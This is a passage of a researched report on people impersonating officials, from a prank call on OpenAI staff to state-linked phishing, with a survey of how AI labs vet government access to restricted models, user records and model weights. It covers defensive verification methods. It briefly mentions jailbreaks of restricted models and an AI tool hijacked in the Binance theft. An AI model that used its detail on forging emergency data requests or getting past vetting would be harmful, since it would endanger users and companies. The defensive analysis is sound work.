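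Giles eventually handed over several of these passwords, for more than one account. Google noticed the attack, locked the accounts and disabled Weber's. Scott-Railton and colleagues describe more than ten exchanges over several weeks, but Giles later found a record of a suspicious login on 4 June, only thirteen days after the first email. The hackers may therefore have gained access faster than the pranksters say they got their meeting with OpenAI.

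Giles was deceived even though few people know more about Russian deception than he does, and his expertise was the reason the invitation seemed normal. He also said the "unhurried pacing" of the exchange kept it credible. Many people have learned that fraudsters rush their victims, so a patient impostor can seem safe to them.

The evidence that Russia was responsible has grown stronger over time. In *What's in an ASP?*, Google's report on the case, Roncone and Shields (2025) called the hackers likely Russian state-sponsored and linked them, with low confidence, to APT29, a group that Western experts attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. By August 2026, Google had raised its confidence in that link to moderate, according to Paganini (2026) in *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp*. CyberInsider adds that Google had high confidence in the Russian connection. Google could still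 be wrong about the agency, but its attribution is much firmer than any published for the choice of OpenAI as a prank target.

The hackers continued after they were exposed. In late June 2025, within days of the two reports, they opened new email accounts with similar names and wrote again to people who had answered them before, still claiming to be from the State Department. In October they were reusing screenshots from June. According to Paganini, they usually approach fewer than five people at a time, so most of their next targets will not have heard from them before. Vovan and Lexus likewise kept using Umerov's name after the Baltic recordings came out. A false identity can apparently keep working despite considerable publicity, as long as the next target hasn't read about it.

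### The false Marco Rubio

In mid-June 2025, someone opened a Signal account in the name of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and used AI to imitate him. The impostor contacted at least five people: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and sent another a text message. The account's display name looked like a State Department email address, but the address did not work, according to ASIS International.

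Voicemail suits a voice clone because the listener can't interrupt, ask an awkward question or keep the speaker talking. A short message also needs to do much less than the false Umerov did, since it only has to persuade someone to reply.

The cable of 3 July warned all US embassies and consulates, and Fortune (2025) reports that the department thought the impostor might be imitating other officials too. The authorities suspected that he wanted information or access to accounts. They had not identified him, and nothing made public since then gives good reason to assume that he was Russian or worked for any government. Goldman (2025) notes that there is also no public evidence that he deceived any of the recipients. The case is famous because of Rubio's name and the cloned voice, but it is the weakest example of successful espionage here.

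The messages fit a pattern the FBI had described in May 2025, when it warned that impostors had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials since April. Many of their targets were current or former officials. The impostors tried to build rapport and then get into the targets' personal accounts, often after suggesting a move to another messaging platform. They could use a captured account to approach the owner's contacts under a name those contacts knew. According to techpartner.news' *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*, the FBI did not immediately say whether it suspected criminals or governments.

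By December, the FBI had traced the activity back to 2023. Its *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) said the impostors had also used the names of White House staff, cabinet members and members of Congress, and had contacted officials' relatives and acquaintances. Once somebody answers, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), the impostors may discuss current events, ask about US policy, propose a meeting with high-ranking officials, or request copies of personal documents or a transfer of money.

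The false Umerov's conversation with OpenAI about the war and American politics would fit the first half of the list in the FBI's warning. OpenAI's staff could not have ruled out from the questions he is known to have asked that he was about to move on to the second half.

Ordinary fraudsters also pose as officials. The FBI has warned about criminals who pretend to be FBI staff and contact people who have already lost money to fraud. The criminals support their story with AI-generated videos and fake websites. The victims have reported a crime and are hoping to hear from an investigator, so the call seems genuine.

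### Support desks, friends and job interviews

Impostors can also pose as someone less prominent than a minister, such as customer support. In early 2026, a profile called "Signal Support" told German politicians, officials and journalists that their Signal accounts were at risk and asked for a code and a PIN. *Signal Phishing Attack* (Bernhard, 2026), a report for the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV, named one victim as Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service. In September, when the FBI seized several websites connected with the attacks, *Nach CORRECTIV-Recherche* (Bernhard, 2026) named another victim, Julia Klöckner, the president of the German parliament.

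This mass operation had approached almost 14,000 accounts by January, according to Reuter (2026) in *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen*. If only one recipient in 200 had complied (an invented rate), the attackers would have taken over about 70 accounts. The hackers who deceived Giles approach so few people that they need a far higher success rate, which helps explain why they are willing to spend weeks on each person.

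CORRECTIV found digital traces leading to Russia and a connection to earlier attacks in Ukraine and Moldova. The US and Dutch governments have since blamed Russia for closely related attacks, though not exactly the same ones. *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported at the end of June that the FBI accused Russian intelligence officers of trying to steal the recovery keys for Signal backups, which let an attacker read old conversations as well as new ones. *Russian hackers use phishing to get access to message backups* (NL Times, 2026) reported that the Dutch intelligence services blamed Russian state hackers for the same practice that week.

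A newer campaign in France and Germany used a pretext much closer to the OpenAI call. *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger* (Hock, 2026) describes messages sent to about half a dozen journalists in the name of a German colleague. The colleague supposedly had something interesting to tell them about the Ukraine negotiations and wanted their views on who should negotiate for Europe. The message ended with an apparent invitation to a Google video call, but the link led to the attackers' site, where they hoped to connect their own device to the recipient's Telegram account.

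It is unclear whether any of the German attempts succeeded. In France, the same attackers seem to have posed as friends and as a pro-Ukrainian organisation. One lawyer received a message that appeared to come from a good friend with whom he often talks about politics. Le Monde reported that three of its journalists and a member of the National Assembly were among those affected. Some of the French messages became public in mid-October, so the campaign was probably running around the time of the OpenAI call, although nobody has connected the two.

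The forensic analysts CORRECTIV consulted found that the French and German messages used the same infrastructure and the same custom-made program. The attackers had also set up a false vote on children's drawings, a trick that Ukraine's cybersecurity agency associates with a particular Russian group. UNN's *Hackers linked to the FSB are targeting European journalists and politicians* (2026) connects the campaign to a unit of the FSB. The technical evidence links the attacks to one another fairly well but is less direct about who ordered them.

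The largest known loss followed sham job interviews. *Binance attackers used fake job interviews* (Moon, 2026) reports that hackers stole $6.34 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in late October 2026. The company's investigation described months of preparation, according to the news site Futurism. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hackers' methods included an interview, a tampered tool for software developers and one of Binance's own AI tools. An interview is a useful pretext because both sides expect to meet strangers, answer probing questions and exchange files.

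The hijacked AI tool attracted a lot of attention, including in the headline of The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new part of the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. If so, the theft began much as the OpenAI prank did, with people who talked their way in.

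The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, within about a week of the theft. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the FBI also published the cryptocurrency addresses where the thieves were keeping the money. Outsiders can use these to follow the funds, but they have to take the FBI's word for who controls the addresses. Even so, the agencies publicly named a specific group, which no one has done for the false Rubio.

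### What the impostor asks for next

These approaches all began in much the same way. Someone with a believable identity raised a subject the target cared about or a problem the target would want to solve. The cases differ mainly in what the impostor wanted after the target answered.

| Target | False identity | What the impostor wanted | Known result | Who was responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
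| Human rights staff, spring 2025 | Ukrainian and other European officials | A login code | At least one mailbox copied | Suspected Russian groups |
| Keir Giles, May 2025 | A US State Department official | Passwords for his email | Several passwords handed over | Probably the Russian state; moderate confidence in APT29 |
| Three foreign ministers and two US politicians, June 2025 | Marco Rubio | Probably information or account access | None known | Unknown |
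| Signal users, early 2026 | Signal's support desk | A code and a PIN | Prominent German victims | Traces lead to Russia |
| French and German journalists and politicians, autumn 2026 | A journalist, a friend, an organisation | Access to Telegram | Unclear | Probably a Russian group |
| Binance, 2026 | A party to a job interview | A way into its systems, then money | $6.34 billion stolen | North Korea, according to the FBI |
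| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Rustem Umerov | A conversation | A 17-minute video published | Vovan and Lexus; no public proof of state direction |

Published accounts of the OpenAI call mention no request for a code, a file or money. The pranksters wanted to keep the conversation going for as long as it was entertaining. A hacker who already had a victim's trust would have little reason to discuss Starlink for seventeen minutes, since every extra question risks a mistake. Most of the hackers in the table needed no mimic or voice clone, because they promised a meeting only as an excuse to send a link and never had to speak.

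The way OpenAI arranged its meeting would have hindered a hacker, whether or not anyone intended it to. By the pranksters' account, Crampton sent the video invitation, so the staff joined through their own company's link. In the cases that Volexity and Hock describe, the impostor supplied the link and used it to carry out the attack. A hacker posing as Umerov would have needed another pretext for asking OpenAI's staff to log in or open something.

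Pranksters, unlike hackers, also want the deception to come out. They gain nothing from a prank until they publish it, and the victim then learns who was on the line and much of what the callers heard. A hacker loses access once the victim notices, so the group with the hijacked Ukrainian account disguised its logins to look as if they came from the victim's own area. Hackers might have kept their access to Giles's mailbox for months if Google had not stepped in. Because hackers hide their access, the known intrusions are mostly those that somebody detected.

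The distinction is not absolute, because hackers sometimes publish material too. Giles suspects that the people who copied his email will release an altered selection of it, and Scott-Railton and colleagues think this likely given the attackers' record. Such a release would resemble the OpenAI prank but be slower and nastier, with forged passages hidden among real ones. Some hackers also make recordings. In 2026, a second group that Google connects to APT29 set up fake WhatsApp calls that captured victims' audio and video and sent them to the attackers. Nobody has said publicly what the recordings were for, but they would be useful to someone who wanted to impersonate the victims later.

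A spy might also want only the conversation, like the pranksters, but keep it secret afterwards, like the hackers. Some of the impostors on the FBI's list discuss current events or ask about policy, which is consistent with this. Such a call would leave no strange login for Google to notice and no video for journalists to find. OpenAI might still have discovered a caller who kept quiet afterwards, depending on what first made the company suspicious.

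A hacker would have treated a successful first call as only the start. Three senior people now believed they knew Umerov, and Baker had offered to talk further about what the defence ministry needed, so the hacker could have contacted them again without an introducer. The hackers who deceived Giles used this kind of head start when they went back to people who had answered them before, even after Google had exposed the scheme. If OpenAI's inquiry began soon after the call, it could still have stopped an impostor who was saving his real request for a second call.

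## What could a false official obtain from an AI company?

The false Umerov could have used a second call to ask for something more useful than conversation. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have much that spies or criminals would want, including unreleased models, records of what customers type into the released ones, and unpublished plans and test results. They also guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Posing as an official would help an impostor a lot in obtaining the plans, but it would hardly help him obtain the weights.

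### Why an official's request no longer stands out

Real officials now contact AI labs so often that hearing from an unfamiliar one is routine, partly because the labs do military work. In June 2025, OpenAI signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department's AI office for work ranging from soldiers' health care to cyber defence, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just signed a huge deal with the US government*. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, describes special versions of the company's Claude models that US security agencies were already using in classified environments.

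Those customers are fairly few, so the labs can get to know them, but there are far more of the newer ones. In April 2026, OpenAI demonstrated a cybersecurity model to about 50 federal specialists in Washington, and that week it also briefed state governments and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). By the end of the month it had promised to open its trusted access programme to governments "at every level", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. In September it offered federal, state, local and tribal governments free licences and half-price usage, under the agreement described in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). The United States has about 90,000 local governments, so nobody at OpenAI can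 know most of the officials who might now write to it.

A call from a government isn't suspicious just because the company has a bad relationship with it. In April 2026, Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, but other US agencies were asking how they could use Mythos, the company's restricted cybersecurity model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

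Officials also give orders. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. The government had told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Two weeks later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer to say that "certain trusted partners" could regain access to Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. Forging such an order could be an easy way to sabotage a company, although Anthropic's lawyers would presumably call the department before complying.

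AI companies also hear from regulators. In a June 2026 executive order, the Trump administration called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), called the result a licensing system in practice. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to the technology site The Next Web. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies.

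A lab that ignored every unexpected and urgent message from a stranger in government would soon be in trouble with a real one.

### Restricted models

An impostor might first ask for a model that the public cannot use. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as hacking and biology. Anthropic's vetting of Mythos users therefore has to prevent much of the misuse that those safeguards prevent in Fable.

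Governments apply through a separate route to join Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access programme. The first question on the form, *Request Daybreak Access*, is whether the applicant is a government entity or directly supports one. In August 2026, OpenAI told applicants that after submitting the form they would have to show government-issued identification and give basic details of their organisation. It limited approved government users to defensive work on an approved mission or on government-validated infrastructure.

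OpenAI has published much less about how it confirms that an applicant works for the government he names. Its help pages list the factors it considers, including identity, risk, intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. For Daybreak Red, the more powerful tier, OpenAI requires "stronger verification" but does not describe it. In April, a source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones.

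Anthropic is more specific. The table shows the proof required by Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026.

| Tier | Main use | What a government team must provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking software flaws | Identity check on the person applying; organisation's name, address and registration number; description of the work |
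| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to find weaknesses | The same, plus the team's name, leader and size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test; one proof of skill |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Proof of authority to test such systems, and reasons why Red Team Access is not enough; Anthropic reviews the application with the US government |

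Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, for the identity check. Persona examines a physical photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. This would stop a man who only claimed to be Rustem Umerov. But a passport doesn't show who its holder works for, so an accomplice could pass the check with his own passport and falsely claim to be an aide in Umerov's agency.

Anthropic requires a company's own red team, but not a government's, to document its employer's security programme, for instance with a recognised certificate or part of an annual report. Anthropic may reasonably assume that a state body needs no such certificate, but this makes a government team easier to invent than a company one. As proof of skill, an impostor could submit a redacted test report, which is not hard to forge. Anthropic does ask for evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot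 usually isn't enough.

Applicants should also use an email address at their organisation's own domain, if it has one. This stops someone with a free Gmail account, but not someone who has taken over a ministry's mailbox, as the hackers did with the Ukrainian government account in 2025. The published lists do not mention calling the ministry, though either company may do so without advertising it.

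The joint review should make Specialized Access the hardest tier for an impostor to enter, because the US government can ask a foreign government about an applicant through its own channels. This review takes longer than the others and has no target date. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks. Vovan and Lexus say they spent several weeks arranging a single conversation, so a patient impostor could wait for any of these decisions.

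An impostor who gained access would still face limits. Both companies restrict what approved users may do, and Anthropic normally keeps records of their use so that it can look for abuse. When customers connect to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface, they must use approved internet addresses. These measures make a stolen login less useful, but they work less well against an impostor whom the company has approved, because he can register his own devices and addresses. The company could cut him off once it discovered him, but he would still know about any flaws the model had already found.

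### Customer records

Police regularly ask technology companies who owns an account and what its owner has written. At an AI company, the answer could include months of conversations about someone's health, legal troubles or unpublished computer code.

Investigators normally need a subpoena, court order or warrant to get user records from a company. When someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury, they can instead send an emergency data request, which bypasses the court. According to the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), criminals were sending false emergency requests from stolen American and foreign government email accounts. PayPal refused one criminal's request for records, which invoked a treaty that lets countries help with each other's investigations and cited a case number and a child-trafficking inquiry.

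Krebs on Security (2024), a news site about cybercrime, reported that one seller charged $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful request and claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries. The fraud works because someone could die if a company delays a genuine request. Verizon, the American telephone company, received more than 36,000 emergency requests in the second half of 2023, nearly 200 a day. It provided records for about 90% of all law enforcement demands it received in that period.

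Newer cases suggest that the business continued after the FBI's warning. According to TechSpot, a hacker calling himself Exempt claimed that his group had made as many as 500 such requests and earned more than $18,000 in a single month, though he had an obvious reason to boast. AppleInsider reported that when the group forged a warrant, it used the name of a judge who was in office that day. A company could call the court, confirm that the judge was real, and still not know whether the judge had signed the warrant.

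Since 1 January 2026, OpenAI's user data policy (OpenAI, 2026) has required all government requests to go through a portal run by Kodex, a company that checks the officials who use it. An emergency request must name the official, describe the danger, and explain why there is no time to go to court and how the data would help. A competent impostor could provide all of this information.

OpenAI normally tells users before it hands over their data, which gives the victim of a fraud a chance to object, but it may also delay this notice in an emergency. Its policy has no separate emergency rule for the contents of conversations, although OpenAI otherwise requires a warrant or its equivalent for them. An impostor who invents a convincing emergency could therefore obtain data without a judge's approval and before the user is told.

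Kodex catches some of these impostors. Krebs on Security reported that Kodex processed 1,597 emergency requests in the year to November 2024, and that 485 of them, about 30%, failed a second check. The rate of fraud could be higher or lower, because honest officers make mistakes and some fakes presumably passed. The portal also lets companies share what they learn, so an impostor whom one company exposes will find it harder to deceive others.

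But a shared portal is also an attractive target. 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants* described hackers targeting police accounts on Kodex. One compromised account showed a page for sending requests to Meta, LinkedIn, Discord and other companies. In 2025, criminals also created a false police account on Google's own portal. *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)* (Paganini, 2025) reported that Google disabled the account and said nobody had used it to make a request.

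OpenAI can check emergency requests more easily than Verizon can because it receives so few. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 in the first half of 2026, about one a week, along with 146 requests for content and 620 for other account data. A small team could telephone the police force named in every emergency request. The published figures do not show how many of the 28 OpenAI granted or how many proved false.

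Anthropic was still taking police requests by email in April 2026. Its *Law Enforcement Requests* lists what an officer should include, such as the agency's address, an official email address and a phone number. The requester supplies all of these, so calling the number would not independently confirm the requester's identity. Anthropic evaluates whether each request is legally valid, but it makes an exception to its requirement for legal process when there is a risk of imminent physical harm or death. It may verify officers in ways it does not publish.

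An impostor can build trust before asking for records. Matt Donahue, who founded Kodex, told Krebs on Security that a false official can begin with a request to freeze an account. This seems to be only a favour, and the person who grants it is more likely to trust the impostor later. At OpenAI, a request to preserve a user's data for 90 days or a friendly video call about Ukraine could serve the same purpose.

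### Plans, test results and introductions

Unpublished plans are the easiest of these things to get, because a person who knows them can reveal them in conversation, as OpenAI's staff did on the call. Test results could be more damaging. Before a release, labs test how well a model can break into computers and how easily users can jailbreak it, meaning trick it into ignoring its safeguards. A list of successful jailbreaks would be valuable to an attacker until the lab fixed them. Engadget reported that the US government acted against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 after Amazon and other companies warned that people could jailbreak them. Real officials urgently wanted information about jailbreaks that week, so a false official who called Anthropic to ask about them might not have seemed suspicious.

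Staff cannot give away what they don't know. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could learn about sensitive algorithms and new products. Such restrictions may leave a policy team knowing little about how a model works. They do less to protect information about a customer's plans or a disagreement among executives, because a policy team needs to know these things to do its job.

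An introduction may be more useful to a false official than either. Suppose that Baker, still believing she had met Umerov, had asked the colleagues who run Daybreak to expect an application from his office. They would have had good reason to trust her. The false official would then have had an introducer inside the company, whom the people he still had to deceive would have trusted more than his original one. A reviewer might still have insisted on the full procedure, but with a senior colleague waiting for the answer.

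### Model weights

A false official could not plausibly ask for the weights of a frontier model. Governments have reasons to use a model, test it or restrict its sale, but none of these normally requires a policy adviser to hand over a copy. Most employees could not provide one anyway.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described 38 ways to attack the systems that protect weights. They also proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attackers a lab at that level should be able to stop.

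| Security level | Attackers the lab should stop | Rough upper limit of their effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
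| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Vovan and Lexus say that the two of them worked for several weeks, apparently without expensive equipment, which puts their operation near RAND's level 2 in scale. But RAND's levels describe how well a lab protects its model weights, so the call does not show that OpenAI was below level 2. A lab can protect its weights against a criminal syndicate and still let impersonators into its meetings.

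RAND did not think any lab could reach level 5 soon, and expected that labs would need help from national security agencies to get there. If that is right, labs will talk with intelligence officials even more often as they improve protection for their weights, and some of those officials will prefer to say little about themselves.

The labs have since described stronger measures. When Anthropic introduced stricter protection for its models in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including a rule that a second person must approve access to the weights. It had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Weights are very large files, so slowing the copying gives the company more time to catch a thief. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second, copying one terabyte would take more than eleven days.

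Anthropic designed these protections mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not promise that they would stop the most capable governments. OpenAI kept some of its technology on computers isolated from outside networks and blocked internet connections unless someone had expressly approved them, according to the same Financial Times report. These descriptions date from 2025 and come largely from the companies themselves, and outsiders cannot readily test them. Still, persuading a policy adviser would not get a caller past a limit on outgoing data.

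A call might help a thief prepare by revealing which engineer works with the weights, what worries them and whose message they would open without thinking. The thief would then need to take over an account, defeat the other controls and copy the files, and the false title would be of little use for most of that.

### Known attempts on AI companies

In the best-known attempt to deceive OpenAI's staff before the prank, hackers posed as a ChatGPT user rather than an official. In 2024, a group believed to be Chinese, which researchers call SweetSpecter, emailed employees at their work and private addresses. The hackers claimed to have a technical problem and attached a file containing malware that could have let them control the recipient's computer. OpenAI reported that October that its defences had stopped the messages before they reached work inboxes, but those defences do not cover private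 inboxes.

A hacker had more success in early 2023. The New York Times reported the following year that the hacker had taken details about OpenAI's technology from an internal forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company built and stored its models.

Attackers can also go through a supplier. In November 2025, OpenAI announced that someone had stolen data from Mixpanel, which analysed how people used one of OpenAI's websites. The theft followed a campaign of fraudulent text messages aimed at Mixpanel's employees. The attacker obtained names, email addresses and approximate locations of some of OpenAI's business customers and developers, but no conversations or passwords. Those details would help someone impersonate OpenAI in emails to them.

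The most worrying and least documented claim from 2026 is that a group linked to China gained access to Mythos 5. Engadget reported that US authorities were concerned about this in June. If the group did gain access, customer vetting or account protection may have failed, but no public evidence shows that anyone posed as an official.

There also seems to be no published case of a false official obtaining a restricted model, a customer's records or model weights from OpenAI or Anthropic. This is only mildly reassuring, because neither the impostor nor the company would be eager to disclose it.

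### How much one policy team can tell us

The prank is good evidence that a person using a foreign official's name could talk to senior OpenAI staff. It is much weaker evidence that such a person could obtain the company's weights or code, because other people guard those and the controls on them do not depend on recognising a minister's voice. The 2023 intrusion supports this distinction, since the hacker read employees' discussions but did not reach the models.

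Wilkins sees "stunning implications" for OpenAI's security practices in the call. The phrase is fair if it refers to the company's dealings with governments, but too strong if it means that two comedians came close to stealing a model. Nobody has reported that they asked for access to anything, so there is no evidence that the call tested the company's access controls.

The separation between teams is less reassuring for trusted access and customer records than for weights, because people decide whether to approve a ministry's application or an emergency request, and a respected colleague may influence them. A deceived policy team can do little more than waste reviewers' time if OpenAI requires reviewers to confirm an applicant's government post themselves, no matter who recommends him. But if they may accept a colleague's assurance instead, the false Umerov could have sent one more friendly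 email and obtained a senior employee's support for an application.

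## How can a company check that an official is who he claims to be?

The simplest independent check on an official's identity is to ask his own government. This takes little more than a phone call, but large institutions still skip it. The US Federal Reserve skipped it in January 2023, before its chair, Jerome Powell, talked for half an hour with Vovan and Lexus, who were posing as Volodymyr Zelensky. Rugaber (2023) reported the hoax that April in *Fed Chair Jerome Powell was tricked into a phone call*. The Fed has since released internal emails and its inspector general's report, so outsiders can follow its mistakes in far more detail than OpenAI's.

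### How the Federal Reserve checked the false Zelensky

On 10 January 2023, Powell's assistant received an email in the name of Kyrylo Tymoshenko, deputy head of Zelensky's office. Disclosure's *How Russian Tricksters Duped the US Fed Chief* (2025), a Bloomberg podcast episode based on the released documents, reports that the email said Zelensky had just had a productive talk with Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, and wanted a similar one with Powell. The Fed's staff accepted an exchange with Lagarde's office lower in the thread as confirmation, and Powell agreed within hours.

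The Fed's international finance division also consulted the Treasury, as it was supposed to. Nobody objected, because Lagarde had recently talked to the same person. But the pranksters had deceived Lagarde too, so her office made the introduction under a false belief, much like the official in San Francisco. Several departments considered the request, but none found out who had sent it.

Three days after the call with Powell, the impostors asked for an introduction to the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, and the assistant gave them her contact details. On 8 February, fifteen days after the call, someone at the Treasury rang the Ukrainian embassy and quickly learned that Zelensky had never requested a meeting. Powell later told investigators that "a simple fix" would be for someone to call the relevant embassy, according to the technology site The Stack.

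### Calls, letters and email addresses

To call back, the company looks up the embassy's or ministry's number and dials it. An incoming call that seems to come from the embassy doesn't prove who is calling, because callers can forge the number on the screen. In a May 2025 warning about people posing as senior US officials, the FBI recommended calling back. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells people who doubt a message to use the contact details on the organisation's official website, not those in the message.

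The company also has to ask about the specific meeting. If OpenAI had asked only whether Umerov ran the Foreign Intelligence Service, or whether Ukraine wanted better AI, the embassy could truthfully have said yes even if the caller was an impostor. OpenAI needed to ask whether Umerov's office had requested this meeting with these people, and to insist that the embassy check with that office. A yes would then show that the real Umerov wanted to talk. This check fails if the company gets the embassy's number from a fake website, or if a diplomat who wants to help guesses the answer. It takes a few minutes of work and perhaps several days of waiting.

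The company can then ask the ministry to confirm in writing who will attend, when, and what they will discuss. A letter is more precise than a phone call, and someone in the government has to take responsibility for it. But a letter that comes through the caller or the introducer is nearly worthless, because letterheads are easy to forge. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General has received reports of fraudulent emails and documents in the names of the Fed and other federal agencies. Written confirmation may also take days, and officials who want discretion may refuse to give it.

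An employee can check the sender's email address in seconds. The false Tymoshenko wrote to the Fed from addresses ending in .net and .team, and nobody there saw this as a warning during two weeks of correspondence. A careful employee would have asked why the president's office was not using a government domain. Mail systems can also reject messages that falsely claim to come from a particular domain, and the NCSC urges organisations to adopt DMARC, a technical standard for this purpose.

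However, a genuine government address shows only that the sender can use that account. The hackers who took over a Ukrainian government mailbox in 2025 would have passed this check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose identity guidelines cover federal online services, does not accept email as a separate channel for confirming a login, partly because a stolen password may be enough to read the email. A company can reasonably stop if the address is wrong, but it still needs to call back if the address is genuine.

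### Checking the person on the line

Even a perfect call back can only confirm that the real official wants a meeting. Someone else could still join in his place. This is unlikely unless the impostor has learned about a real appointment, which a spy might do by reading an aide's email.

A code phrase can confirm an official's identity if the two sides agreed on it at an earlier meeting. The FBI recommends secret words to families, and the same method would suit a company and a minister. Baker and Zier could in principle have agreed on one with the real Umerov when they met him. The phrase costs nothing, though suggesting it may be awkward. It fails if someone overhears it or an aide puts it in an email, and it is useless for a first contact.

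For a first contact, the company can use a one-time number instead. Its staff choose six random digits and give them to the official's office when they call it back. When the meeting begins, they ask the guest to read the number out. An impostor with one guess has a one in a million chance of getting it right. In *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations* (2023), the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA include one-time passwords and PINs among the ways to confirm who is joining a sensitive call. Staff should not confuse this number with their own login codes, which they should never send to the guest because hackers ask for those.

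Video is weaker evidence than a one-time number. It exposes an impostor who has made no effort to look like the official, but good make-up or a live deepfake can fool it. Still, asking the caller to turn on his camera takes almost no effort, and if he refuses, the company can postpone the conversation until it has checked his identity another way.

A meeting in person is much harder to fake, especially inside an embassy or ministry, where staff have to let the official in. The highest of NIST's three levels of identity proofing normally requires an applicant to go to a controlled site and deal with a trained agent. An impostor at an embassy would also risk arrest, unlike one on a video call from Moscow. But travel is expensive, and a wartime intelligence chief can't fly to California to discuss software. A reasonable compromise would be for him to join by video from his embassy in Washington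 or his headquarters in Kyiv, with a company employee there to see him.

Cryptographic credentials suit partners who talk often. The official's device holds a private key, which never leaves it, and the company keeps the matching public key. At the start of a call, the company sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the company checks the signature with the public key. Recording one exchange doesn't help an impostor, because the next call uses a different number. Zier suggested hardware keys to the false Umerov to protect Ukraine's access to OpenAI's model. OpenAI could have used a similar key to check the caller's identity.

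A signature proves that somebody has the device and can unlock it, so the method fails if the official lends the device to an aide or a thief gets past its lock. It also depends on the company having received the right public key. NIST distinguishes between identity proofing, which establishes who someone is, and authentication, which later recognises the same person. If OpenAI had accepted a key from the false Umerov, he could have passed the signature check on every later call. Companies therefore still need to call the official back or meet him in person before they exchange keys.

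In 2022, Walker made three technical recommendations for national leaders: better screening of calls, key exchanges for stronger encryption, and identification tools such as voice recognition software. The advice on screening remains the most useful, since Walker found that the failures up to then had been mostly procedural. Voice recognition software might still expose a human mimic, but a match is weaker evidence of identity now that voice clones are cheap. Walker also warned that leaders probably overestimate how well they know one another and may miss a slight difference in voice or personality.

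### The attempt on the OSCE in April 2021

In April 2021, someone using Volkov's name tried to arrange a conference call with the Parliamentary Assembly of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The Assembly's staff found the message "rather strange", so they wrote to the real Volkov and learned that he had not sent it, according to The Moscow Times' *Notorious Russian Pranksters Foiled in Latest Hoax*. Volkov mocked the letter's "absolutely terrible English" and attributed it to Vovan and Lexus. They had not commented when the article appeared, so the attribution depends on his judgement, though they had used his name to contact Amnesty International two months earlier.

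The staff's check took one email and no special technology, and it succeeded because the email reached Volkov himself. The Moscow Times does not report which address they used, but it can't have been the impostor's, or he would have assured them that everything was in order.

They also had some luck, because the letter was strange enough to make them check. A language model could now write the same letter in flawless English, so a company that checks only strange-looking requests will miss well-written fakes. Volkov said this was at least the tenth failed attempt to fool international figures in his name, but a man posing as him got through to several parliaments that spring.

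### What to do before a check fails

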